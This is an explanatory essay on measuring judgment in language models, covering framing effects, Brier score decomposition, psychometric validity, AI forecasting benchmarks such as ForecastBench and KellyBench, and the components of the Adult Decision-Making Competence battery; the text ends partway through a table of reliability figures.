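# Measuring AI Judgment Beyond Calibration and Forecast Accuracy

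## What it means to measure judgment

Judgment is the ability to make sound estimates and choices when the available facts do not settle the question, such as how likely a patient is to recover or whether to operate. Psychologists have tested it in people for decades. Researchers now test it in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because people consult them about their health, savings and legal disputes. A common test is to ask a model for probabilities and compare them with what later happened. But good judgment also includes abilities that this test does not measure, such as giving the same advice when someone rewords the question, seeing how a situation looks to another person, and recognising when somebody else should decide.

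One test of judgment is whether a model gives the same advice when a question is reworded without changing the odds. For example, someone with a chronic illness might ask whether to start a treatment that a doctor has recommended, described as having either a 60% chance of a good outcome or a 40% chance of not producing one. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 240 such scenarios from medicine, finance, careers and law, at four levels of probability, and asked each time for a "yes", a "no" or an "uncertain". The recommendation changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases. Reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" under the positive wording to "no" under the negative one.

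Psychologists call this a framing effect, a change of choice caused by rewording a problem without changing its substance. An older experiment in *Cognitive Biases and Artificial Intelligence* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2024) found a large framing effect in OpenAI's GPT-4, though the model handled probability well. GPT-4 answered clinical cases in the roles of many different doctors. It recommended lung cancer surgery 75% of the time when the case gave survival figures, but 12% of the time when it gave mortality figures. Yet on a question about a positive screening test, where doctors often forget how rare the disease is, GPT-4 corrected for false positives in 94% of answers to one version and 93% to the other. *Flipping Patients and Frames* recounts a classic study of the surgery case, in which Tversky and colleagues asked patients and Harvard physicians to choose between surgery and radiation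 for lung cancer. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, reports that earlier studies of physicians found a gap of 34 percentage points on a similar case, compared with GPT-4's 63. Google's Gemini-1.0-Pro showed no gap.

These are older models, and the effect is not universal. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Ge and colleagues, which found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were largely insensitive to gain-loss framing. Even if newer models do better, the measurement problem remains. An examiner who scored GPT-4 only on its answers about the screening test would have found almost nothing wrong. What should a measure of judgment include besides accurate probabilities, and how could anyone tell whether it measured judgment or something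 else, such as skill at reading test questions?

### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between a forecaster's stated confidence and how often they are right. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives claims a 70% probability, about 70% of them turn out to be true. Calibration has to be measured over many forecasts, because the outcome of a single 70% forecast provides very little evidence.

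The usual overall score for probability forecasts comes from a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its modern form the Brier score is the average squared gap between the forecast probability *f* and the outcome *x*, where *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (f − x)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 0% or 100% scores 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong.

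Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs, and the squared gap has this property. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is *p* but announces *f*. The expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second term. The first is smallest, at zero, when *f* equals *p*, so forecasters minimize their expected score by announcing what they believe.

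Calibration is only one part of the score. For example, three doctors might forecast recovery for 40 patients, 28 of whom (70%) will recover. Ana knows only the overall rate, so she says 70% for everybody. Ben can tell which patients are more likely to recover. He says 90% for 30 of them, of whom 27 recover, and 10% for the other ten, of whom one recovers. Cleo sorts the patients into the same two groups but is underconfident, so she says 60% for the first group and 40% for the second.

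| Doctor | Forecasts | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% for all 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 90% for 30, 10% for 10 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Cleo | 60% for 30, 40% for 10 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

Ana's forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't distinguish one patient from another, so they would be useless for deciding whom to treat first. Cleo's forecasts are better than Ana's, even though they are badly calibrated.

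The middle columns come from a standard way of splitting the score, which Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, sets out. Group the forecasts by the probability stated. Calibration error is the average squared distance between each stated probability and the frequency with which the event followed it. Resolution is the average squared distance between those frequencies and the overall rate, so it is large when different forecasts precede different results. The Brier score equals calibration error, minus resolution, plus a third term for how uncertain the events were to begin with, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. That last term has nothing to do with the quality of the forecasts, as the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert point out. It does mean that nobody should compare raw Brier scores from an easy set of questions with those from a hard one. (Meteorologists call calibration "reliability",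 a word that psychologists use for something else.)

Brown's data include a real case like Cleo's. Two forecasters predicted icing conditions for aircraft near several large American cities, once in an outlook 12 to 18 hours ahead and again for the next one to eight hours. The outlooks were close to perfectly calibrated. The short-term forecasts were too high. When the forecasters said 50%, icing occurred only about a quarter of the time. But the short-term forecasts had a better Brier score than the outlooks, 0.17 against 0.21, and their score was still better after adjusting for the difficulty of the two sets.

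Calibration is also easier to improve than resolution. Anyone with a long enough record of Cleo's forecasts and their outcomes could replace each 60% with 90% and each 40% with 10%, which would give her Ben's score. Relabelling Ana's forecasts would not help distinguish between her patients, because she gave them all the same forecast. Toth, Talagrand and Zhu (2005) make the general point in *The Attributes of Forecast Systems* that statistical correction can repair calibration if conditions stay stable, whereas better resolution takes more knowledge of whatever is being forecast. Calibration still matters, because a patient who took Cleo's 60% at face value might refuse a treatment that works nine times in ten.

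A good Brier score is therefore harder to achieve than good calibration. But it is calculated only from stated probabilities and outcomes, so it doesn't measure what the forecaster recommends. Ben could keep his score of 0.09 while recommending surgery to patients who are told the chance of survival and radiation to patients who are told the chance of death.

### Correspondence, coherence and their substitutes

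Researchers who study judgment have long used a second standard alongside accuracy. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes two "gold standards", correspondence and coherence. Correspondence is how well a judgment agrees with the facts, which the Brier score measures. Coherence is how well judgments agree with one another under the rules of logic and probability. A doctor who gives a patient a 70% chance of recovery and a 40% chance of no recovery is incoherent whatever happens to the patient, because the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

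Coherence and accuracy can each exist without the other. Someone who gives a patient a 10% chance of recovery and a 90% chance of no recovery is coherent, because the probabilities add up to 100%, but is badly wrong if nearly all similar patients recover. Testers can check coherence immediately, without waiting months for an outcome.

Framing effects count as failures of coherence because they break a rule that Tversky and Kahneman called description invariance, which requires equivalent descriptions of a problem to lead to the same choice. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* disputes that this is a general norm of rational behaviour. The objection has some merit, because the choice of words carries information in ordinary conversation. A surgeon who mentions how many patients survive, rather than how many die, may be hinting that the operation is worth having, and a listener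 can reasonably take the hint. The objection is weaker when a tester has written both versions from a template and the wording reflects nobody's opinion, although a model has no reliable way to detect this.

Coherence is also a low standard, because a model that gave the same bad advice under both wordings would pass a framing test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own benchmark, where most scenarios leave out what the person wants and so have no correct recommendation.

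Nobody can look up the right answer for many real judgments, such as a prison sentence or an essay grade. For these judgments, Mellers and colleagues describe two "silver standards", consistency (judging similar cases similarly) and discrimination (judging different cases differently). They cite an experiment by Skånér and colleagues, who asked 27 general practitioners to estimate the probability of heart failure in 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. The researchers could not find out what had happened to the patients, but they could compare each doctor's two estimates for the same case. These were within 10 percentage points of each other 62% of the time and more than 20 points apart 13% of the time.

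Consistency alone is as easy to fake as calibration. Using Ana's trick, a doctor could write 50% on every case and be perfectly consistent, and only a test of discrimination would reveal the problem. Meeting both silver standards is still only a minimum requirement, since a doctor who read the signs of heart failure exactly backwards could do it.

A language model can look much more consistent when a tester repeats a question than when the tester rewords it. In a follow-up with three models, Zhang and colleagues ran each question several times in two wordings. Answers to the same wording disagreed in only 7.1% of comparisons, so a tester who just repeated the prompt would have judged the models fairly consistent, but answers across the two wordings disagreed in 34.3%.

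### How psychologists validate a test

Psychologists ask for evidence that a test of judgment measures judgment. They begin with the construct, the unobserved ability or trait that a test is meant to measure, and treat the answers as its visible effects. AI benchmark builders tend instead to gather a large set of tasks and let the selection define the ability, often vaguely (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025, *Large language model psychometrics*). That is good enough for ranking models on those tasks, but it doesn't establish what a high score means anywhere else.

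Reliability is the consistency of a test's scores across items or repeated sittings. If a model's framing score on Monday bears little relation to its score on Tuesday, or if half the items rank ten models one way and the other half rank them differently, the score is mostly noise. Noise also makes real relationships look weaker. Mellers and colleagues combined several judgment tasks into one score and tested how well it identified "superforecasters", people from the top 2% of a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. In their first survey the correlation was 0.46, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The standard correction, which divides the correlation by the square root of the test's reliability, raised it to 0.73. These two figures imply a reliability of only about 0.40. The corrected figure estimates the correlation for a perfectly reliable test, so it overstates how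 well the actual test identifies superforecasters.

A reliable test may still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a test's scores as measures of the intended quality.

Convergent validity means a score agrees with other measures of the same thing. Zhang and colleagues had people rate how risky each model's answer made an action sound, and these ratings correlated at 0.70 with the risk score the model supplied. The correlation was only 0.31 for how directly the answer steered the user, so the model's own score is a poor substitute for human ratings of directness.

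Discriminant validity requires, conversely, that the score not agree too closely with measures of something else. Mellers and colleagues report that accuracy in the forecasting tournaments correlated with intelligence at just 0.23, which is a reason to think that forecasting skill is more than intelligence.

Criterion validity means that a test's score correlates with an outcome that people care about for its own sake. The link between the combined judgment score and superforecaster status is an example, because superforecasters earned that status by forecasting real events. Psychologists have gathered these kinds of evidence for human tests such as the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery (A-DMC). Whether that evidence carries over to a language model depends on measurement invariance, which means that a test relates to its construct in the same way in two populations.

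Incremental validity is how much a test improves the prediction of an outcome beyond what existing measures provide. Suppose that models' scores on general benchmarks explain 40% of the variation in doctors' ratings of the models' medical advice. A framing test that raises the figure to 48% is worth adding. If the figure stays at 40%, the test is redundant, even if it is reliable and its items are well written.

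This may be the hardest requirement to meet for language models. Ye and colleagues review two analyses in which a single factor, resembling general ability, underlay models' scores across many benchmarks, and a third that needed three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. If one factor accounts for most of the differences between models, a new test of judgment will probably rank them much as the old benchmarks did, and its designers will have to show that the part of the scores this factor doesn't explain predicts something.

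## Forecasting benchmarks and what their scores leave out

Forecasting is the part of judgment that AI researchers can test most cleanly, because they can eventually check forecasts against what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one of the main tests, ForecastBench, which asks about events that haven't happened yet. As Epoch AI points out, this means a model can't have seen the answers in its training data. By late 2026 the best AI systems were doing about as well on such questions as the best human forecasters. This makes them good judges only if forecasting is a large enough part of judgment.

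### How the benchmarks work

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's public data, describes how the benchmark works. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "dataset questions", which software generates from templates and public statistics, such as whether a share price will be higher on a given date. The other half are "market questions", which come from platforms where people bet on events or estimate their probability. Forecasters give a probability for each question, and once the answer is known, the organisers calculate the squared error, as in the Brier score.

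Forecasters join at different times and answer different questions, so the organisers also adjust for difficulty. On market questions, they subtract the squared error of the market price on the day the forecast was due. Suppose the price implies an 80% chance, a model forecasts 90%, and the event happens. The model's squared error is 0.01 and the market's is 0.04, so the adjusted score is −0.03. A negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. The organisers then convert the results to a "Brier Index", on which a perfect forecaster gets 100 and an uninformed guesser gets about 50.

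Another benchmark, Prophet Arena, also collects live questions continuously. According to *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), Prophet Arena measures economic value as well as accuracy and calibration. Economic value is what the forecasts would be worth to someone who bet on them, and it can differ sharply from accuracy. A forecast of 99% earns an excellent Brier score if the event happens, but it is worth nothing to a bettor when the market price is also 99%. A correct forecast of 60% is worth money when the market price is 50%. However, if testers turn forecasts into bets by a fixed rule, the profit measures only the forecasts, because the model never decides whether to bet or how much to stake.

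### How the best systems compare with people

ForecastBench's human benchmark is a group of superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters' lead over the best language models at 0.017 Brier points, about a year of progress, and projected that models would catch up in November 2026. In July 2026, four months earlier than projected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions.

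The human forecasts in this comparison date from 2024, and the institute warns that the comparison grows less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated their forecasts very little, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment has a stake in this because it sells superforecasting, but the objection is fair. The AI systems were compared with the median human forecast, and the superforecasters might have done better under their normal working conditions.

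A live competition on the forecasting platform Metaculus gives a similar picture without the old data. Ten professional forecasters and a group of AI bots answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points a question, a difference far too small to be statistically significant, though four of the professionals finished ahead of every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) goes slightly further, saying that AI forecasters "equal or beat" top human performance on traditional questions.

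ForecastBench's market scores need more care to interpret because forecasters see the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus calculates that anyone who copied that price would score 70.9 on the Brier Index. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None did significantly better after correcting for the number of tests, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. The institute also runs its own models on the same questions with and without the price, and without the tools that competitors may use. These models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, so on these questions most of an ordinary model's improvement over a blind guess comes from the market price.

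### The case that judgment is mostly forecasting

Someone might accept all this and still think that judgment is almost entirely forecasting. A patient choosing between surgery and radiation wants to know how each would turn out, and accurate forecasts may make the choice easy. Many abilities that seem separate also involve prediction. Knowing whom to trust means predicting who will be right, and tact means predicting how people will react to a remark. Someone who was bad at all these predictions could hardly have good judgment.

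Forecasting scores are also hard to game because they depend on what actually happens. A confident, well-written answer may impress a human grader, but it has no effect on whether a bill passes or a company goes bankrupt. Tests of other parts of judgment usually need a person to decide the right answer, and that person may be wrong. A model can still improve its forecasting score by copying a market price, but testers can measure how much this helps, as Dominus did.

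The main counterargument is that even perfect forecasts don't settle what to do. *Prediction Machines*, by Agrawal and colleagues, treats prediction and judgment as separate parts of a decision, and defines judgment as weighing trade-offs. Suppose surgery offers a better chance of living ten years but a higher risk of dying within a month. Two patients can agree on every probability and reasonably choose differently, because one badly wants to see a grandchild born in the spring. A defender of forecasting could reply that the patients are predicting how much each outcome would matter to them. That is partly true, but it extends "forecasting" well beyond what any benchmark tests, since no ForecastBench question, for example, involves working out what a particular person cares about.

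The forecasts that decisions depend on are also the hardest to score. Most benchmark questions are about events that the forecaster's actions don't affect. Making a decision requires conditional forecasts, such as what will happen if a patient has surgery and what will happen if she has radiation instead. She can have only one first treatment, so only one of the two forecasts can be checked. Randomised trials can provide the missing comparison for common treatments, but a company deciding whether to enter a new market can't run one. Alexander puts conditional forecasts first in a list of remaining challenges for AI forecasters.

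### The same forecasts with different stakes

Two people with identical forecasts can end up with very different amounts of money when they bet. Suppose Dina and Emil can bet repeatedly on an event that both correctly believe has a 60% chance, at even odds, so a winning bet earns as much as the bettor staked. Dina stakes 20% of her money each time and Emil stakes 50% of his. Their forecasts are perfectly calibrated and have the same average Brier score, 0.24.

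A bettor's money multiplies from one round to the next, so the usual measure of progress is the expected growth of its logarithm. For someone who stakes a fraction *f* of their money, this is:

expected log growth = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f)

Dina's expected growth is about +0.020 a round and Emil's is about −0.034. The table shows what happens if they and a more cautious bettor, who stakes 10%, each start with £1,000 and play 100 rounds.

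| Stake each round | Expected log growth | Money after 60 wins and 40 losses | Average over all possible runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.015 | £4,500 | £7,200 |
| 20% (Dina) | +0.020 | £7,500 | £50,500 |
| 50% (Emil) | −0.034 | £33 | £13.8 million |

Dina's stake makes her money grow fastest in the long run. It comes from a formula called the Kelly criterion, which Grady and colleagues give as f* = (rp − (1 − p))/r. Here *p* is the chance of winning and *r* is the profit on each pound staked if the bet wins. With *p* at 0.6 and *r* at 1, f* is 0.2, or 20% of her money. Anyone who stakes more than about 39% of their money on each bet in this game will lose money in the long run, even though the odds are in their favour.

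A defender of forecasting could say that Emil did make a bad forecast, because if he had tried to predict his own wealth after 100 rounds, he would have seen that he would probably lose nearly everything. This is a good reply, and it suggests that some bad decisions come from failing to ask a question rather than from answering it badly. But it doesn't settle whether Emil staked too much, because his average result, shown in the last column of the table, is far higher than Dina's. A few very lucky runs would make him enormously rich, and someone who cared only about the average would stake even more than he did. Most people would rather have Dina's prospects, but that preference is about risk and doesn't follow from the 60%.

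The right stake also depends on how much bettors trust their own forecasts. If the true chance is 55% instead of 60%, Dina's 20% stake gives her essentially no growth, while a 10% stake gives her growth of about 0.005 a round. Grady and colleagues note that William Benter, who built a computer system for betting on horse races in Hong Kong, bet only a fraction of the Kelly stake to allow for errors in the system's estimates.

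### Betting on a football season

Grady and colleagues built KellyBench to test whether AI models could do all of this themselves. Each model bet on matches in a simulation of the 2023–24 English Premier League season, starting with the equivalent of £100,000. On each of 120 matchdays, it saw the fixtures and real bookmakers' odds, and it could write its own statistical software using decades of past results. It then had to place at least one bet, of as little as a penny, before receiving the results.

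Five models each bet through the season five times, and all five lost money on average. Only three of the 25 runs made a profit, and six lost everything. The last column of the table shows each model's log loss minus the market's, for the bets the model placed. Log loss, like the Brier score, is lower for better forecasts, so a positive gap means that the model forecast worse than the market.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run | Log loss compared with the market |
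|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | +0.016 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | +0.016 |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | +0.054 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | +0.068 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | +0.080 |

An earlier version of the test included three more models, two of which could barely operate the simulation. Arcee Trinity placed no bets in two of its three runs, and Grok 4.20 twice declared the season finished before it ended.

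Grady and colleagues conclude that bad forecasts were the main cause of the losses and that bad staking made them worse. The mathematics of betting supports the first part. For someone who divides their money among the outcomes in proportion to their beliefs, at fair odds, expected log growth is:

growth = D(p*‖q) − D(p*‖p)

Here *p** stands for the true probabilities, *q* for those implied by the market's odds and *p* for the bettor's own. *D* measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. Dina's beliefs match the truth, so her second term is zero, and the first is the 0.020 she gains each round. Bettors whose forecasts are further from the truth than the market's will lose money, however good those forecasts are by ordinary standards. The models faced a harder test because the bookmakers' odds also included a margin of about 5.3%.

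Bad forecasts explain why the models made no profit, but not why some lost everything. A model that knew it couldn't beat the market could have bet pennies and finished the season with almost all of its £100,000. One run of GPT-5.4 switched to penny bets after working out that it had no advantage. Other models had the relevant knowledge but failed to use it. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function to calculate cautious Kelly stakes but never managed to run it when placing bets. One of its runs ended with an accidental bet of about £114,000, 98% of its remaining money, on a match between Burnley and Luton. In seven of the 25 runs, the model wrote Kelly code and never used it. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised that its apparent advantage on a Burnley match was implausible but still followed its statistical model.

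The comparison with people is suggestive but weak. A person with two years' experience of modelling football spent up to a week building a strategy that returned 5.1% on 39 bets, but would lose money in 38% of seasons according to its own probabilities. An AI researcher who was new to betting lost 4.3%. An extra experiment gives better evidence of what the models lacked. Experts from betting funds had written a marking scheme for good strategies, and Claude Opus 4.6 met 26.5% of it. When Grady and colleagues showed it the scheme, it met 55% and lost 0.7% on average over three runs. So part of its original trouble seems to have been choosing a method rather than carrying one out.

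The season was over before the models finished training, so they may have known some results. One run of GPT-5.4 recalled that Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City, although it still followed its statistical model as instructed. Such knowledge could only have helped, which makes the losses more striking. But these models date from early 2026 and were working without web access in one of the most efficient betting markets in the world. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) recounts meeting the founder of a forecasting company who said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. A founder's account of a spectacular success is poor evidence of how such systems usually do, but it is a reason not to read KellyBench as proof that AI can't make money from forecasts.

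### Running a company

In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested a slower kind of decision with a simulation that business schools use for teaching. The player manages a battery company for eight periods and divides its research budget between an established technology, which brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, and a new one. The score combines total profit, total revenue and the new technology's revenue at the end. Allen and McDonald ran 34 models through the simulation, disguising its details in case it appeared in the models' training data, and compared their results with past results from 249 MBA students.

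Scores on the simulation rose with successive models for a while and then fell. OpenAI's o3-mini, released in early 2025, scored highest, and several others from around that time also beat the students' average. Newer and generally more capable models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, scored below that average. The newest models should have scored highest if the simulation only repeated what general benchmarks already measure, which is a concern with tests of judgment.

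Allen and McDonald attribute part of the decline to a bias towards the existing business. The newer models made high profits but invested too little in the new battery. The scores don't show whether these models underestimated demand for the new battery or predicted it correctly and preferred to take the profit now. A tester could find out by asking each model to forecast sales under several budgets before it chose one. A model that predicted demand correctly may not have made a mistake. It would have lost points because the score gives weight to future growth, and an owner who planned to sell the company soon might prefer its choices. This is the kind of trade-off that Agrawal and colleagues call judgment, and here the testers settled it when they designed the score.

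### Whether models act on the probabilities they state

A language model may make a bad decision because its forecast was bad, because it used a good forecast badly, or because the probability it stated isn't the one that guided its choice. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) test for the third possibility in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, using medical diagnosis. They show a model a case and ask how likely the patient is to have a condition. In a separate conversation, so that one answer can't influence the other, they show it the same case and ask for a decision, such as "yes", "no" or abstaining. They compare the two answers with each other and with the true diagnosis, across four medical settings and several model families.

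Yamin and colleagues look for patterns in a model's decisions that no consistent set of values could explain. They don't assume that any particular decision is correct, because a model that answers "yes" at a probability of only 10% may give much more weight to a missed disease than to a false alarm. They also allow for risk aversion and some randomness in the model's choices.

A model's decisions can contain more information than its stated probabilities. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. Its forecasts for this group are perfectly calibrated. If the model acts on that 30% alone, it should say "yes" at the same rate for sick and healthy patients, apart from chance. But suppose it says "yes" for 24 of the 30 sick patients and only 14 of the 70 healthy ones. It must have used information about these patients that it left out of its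 stated probability. Yamin and colleagues measure this discrepancy by predicting the model's decisions from its stated probabilities, then checking how much the prediction improves when they add the true diagnosis.

A model like this makes better decisions than its stated probabilities would suggest, so a Brier score would understate how well it can assess patients. The problem is neither bad forecasting in the usual sense nor bad use of forecasts. This also matters to anyone who relies on a model's stated confidence, because if that number has little connection with what the model does, correcting it may not improve the decisions.

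Other patterns are more direct evidence that a model uses its probabilities badly. As the stated probability rises, a model's preference for "yes" over "no" should move in only one direction. If it usually says "yes" at 40%, "no" at 60% and "yes" again at 80%, no fixed view of the costs and benefits explains its choices, provided those numbers are its real beliefs. Decisions about the same patient should also fit a single belief. A model that treats a disease as likely when deciding on a scan shouldn't treat it as unlikely when deciding on a drug, unless the scan has changed the evidence.

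Like coherence, consistency between beliefs and choices is a limited test. Yamin and colleagues point out that someone who stated random probabilities and made random decisions would show no hidden information. Only a comparison with the patients' actual diagnoses would reveal that the answers were worthless.

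## The Adult Decision-Making Competence battery

KellyBench and the battery-company simulation evaluated decisions by their results. Psychologists more often give people short hypothetical problems, each of which tests whether they follow one principle of good decision-making, such as ignoring money they can't get back. Decision-making competence is the ability to follow these principles. The Adult Decision-Making Competence battery (A-DMC) is a widely used set of such problems. It has six components, and only one measures calibration.

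### From seven tasks to six

Researchers had long studied when people break these principles, but paid less attention to whether some people break them more than others. Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff were able to test this in the late 1990s, when a research centre in Pittsburgh was following a group of boys into adulthood to study drug abuse. They gave 110 of the group, then about 19 years old, seven tasks adapted from laboratory experiments. Those who did well on one task tended to do well on others, and in 2005 Parker and Fischhoff published the tasks as a measure of youth decision-making competence.

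In *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence*, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2007) then adapted the tasks for adults of all ages. They added questions, replaced some yes-or-no choices with six-point scales, and asked about topics such as personal finance. They gave the new version to 360 people from the Pittsburgh area, aged 18 to 88.

One of the seven tasks, path independence, was dropped. It tested whether people make the same choice when a gamble is presented all at once or in stages. One question offered a coin flip for $100 or a sure $50. Another asked people to suppose that they had already flipped once and got heads, then offered the same options. Parker and Weller (2015), in *Greater decision-making competence is associated with greater expected-value sensitivity*, explain that the task was unreliable and that scores on it had no consistent relationship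 with the other tasks or with people's behaviour.

The answers were still useful under a different scoring rule. Parker and Weller took 18 of the gambles and counted how often each of 525 young people chose the option with the higher expected value, which is the average result weighted by probability. This count correlated at 0.28 with the youth competence score, so high scorers tended to be better at telling good gambles from bad ones. They were no more daring or cautious than anyone else, since the number of gambles people accepted didn't correlate with the score (0.01).

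### The six components

Resistance to framing measures whether people make the same choice when the wording of a problem changes. One problem concerns a pesticide that threatens 1,200 endangered animals. People see it once in terms of animals saved and again, after other tasks, in terms of animals lost.

| Wording | Option A | Option B | Expected result of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved | 600 saved for sure | 75% chance of saving 800, 25% chance of saving none | 0.75 × 800 = 600 saved |
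| Lost | 600 lost for sure | 75% chance of losing 400, 25% chance of losing 1,200 | 0.75 × 400 + 0.25 × 1,200 = 600 lost |

The two options have the same expected value, and each option is the same in both wordings. People rate their preference from 1 (definitely A) to 6 (definitely B). Neither option is correct, so people lose points only for the gap between their two ratings. Someone who answers 2 and then 5 has a gap of 3. The score is 5 minus the average gap over 14 pairs of problems. *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2018) reports an average score of 4.1 in a sample of 214 adults aged 30, which is an average gap of about 0.9 points.

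Seven of the pairs are choices like this one, including a version of the surgery-or-radiation problem on which GPT-4's advice changed so much. In the other seven, people rate one thing, such as ground beef labelled either "80% lean" or "20% fat". The two options in a choice problem don't always have equal expected values. In a problem about a disease that threatens 600 people, one programme saves 200 for sure and the other has a 33% chance of saving everyone, an expected value of 198. The scoring still works because the difference is the same in both wordings.

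The questions on sunk costs (costs that nobody can recover) do have a right answer. In one of the ten problems, you order a big dessert after a large meal, and after a few bites you are full and would rather not eat any more. You rate your choice on a scale from 1 (eat more) to 6 (stop), and the score is the average rating across the problems. Since you would rather stop, the main reason left to continue is that you have already bought the dessert.

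The "applying decision rules" subtest measures whether people can follow someone else's method of choosing. Each of the ten questions has a table rating five DVD players from 1 to 5 on features such as picture and sound quality. In one, Lisa wants the player with the highest average rating. The answer is player E, whose ratings of 4, 4, 2 and 4 average 3.5, ahead of player C at 3.25. In a harder question, Julie wants the most reliable brand but will give up one point of reliability for each gain of at least two points in picture quality. The score is the percentage of correct answers.

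The consistency in risk perception component measures whether people's probability estimates are consistent with each other, without checking them against outcomes. People estimate the chance of ten events, such as a car accident or a move to another state, over the next year and again over the next five years. The score is the percentage of 20 comparisons between answers that obey the rules of probability. Someone who gives a 10% chance of a car accident next year should give a 90% chance of an accident-free year, and at least a 10% chance of an accident within five years. A person could put the chance of dying in a terrorist attack this year at 50% and still get full marks if their other answers were consistent with that estimate and each other.

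The battery measures how well people recognize social norms. They judge whether it is "sometimes OK" to do each of 16 things, such as stealing under certain circumstances or arriving late for appointments, and separately estimate how many out of 100 people their age would say yes. The score is the rank correlation between a person's estimates and the percentages of people in the sample who actually said yes. It runs from −1 to 1, and the 30-year-olds averaged 0.49. Only the order matters, so someone who overestimated every figure by 20 points could still score 1. The right answers also depend on who takes the test. *Decision-Making Competence, Social Orientation, Time Style, and Perceived Stress* uses a Swedish version that leaves out six of the 16 behaviours as inappropriate for Sweden.

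Under/overconfidence is the calibration component. People mark 34 statements, such as "Alcohol causes dehydration", as true or false, and say how sure they are on a scale from 50% (just guessing) to 100%. The score is:

score = 1 − |average confidence − proportion correct|

Someone who is 80% confident on average and gets 70% right scores 0.90. This measure is much cruder than the calibration error meteorologists use, because it compares only two averages. Suppose Farah is 100% sure of half her answers and gets 50% of those right, while she is guessing, and so 50% sure, on the other half and gets all of those right. Her average confidence and her accuracy are both 75%, so she gets a perfect score even though she was less accurate when she was more confident. Her calibration error, by the method Brown describes, would be 0.25, the same as if she had been 100% sure of every answer and got half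 of them right.

The overall A-DMC score is the average of the six component scores, each standardized using the sample's mean and spread. It therefore shows how someone compares with the other people in the sample, not how close they came to perfect decisions.

The framing and risk components test coherence, while the norms and confidence components test correspondence. Parker and Fischhoff originally chose the tasks to cover four skills, which *The Network Structure of Decision-Making Competence in Chinese Adults* (Peng, Ren and colleagues, 2020) lists as judging how likely things are, judging how much outcomes matter, combining the two, and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Parker and Fischhoff left out another skill, working out what the options are, because it didn't suit a standardised test. This is a large gap, because people outside a laboratory seldom get a list of options.

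### How well the components hold together

Psychologists often estimate reliability with Cronbach's alpha, which is near 0 when a component's questions have little in common and near 1 when they rank people in much the same way. Researchers usually look for at least 0.7. The table gives Parker and colleagues' alpha values for each component in two youth samples and two adult samples. The last column is from a factor analysis, a method for finding an unobserved ability that could explain why the component scores rise and fall together.

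| Component | Youth, first sample | Youth, later sample | Adults aged 18–88 | Adults aged 30 | Factor loading at age 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to framing | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Resistance to sunk costs | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| Applying decision rules | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Under/overconfidence | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| Consistency in risk perception | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.36 |
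| Recognizing social norms | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.27 |

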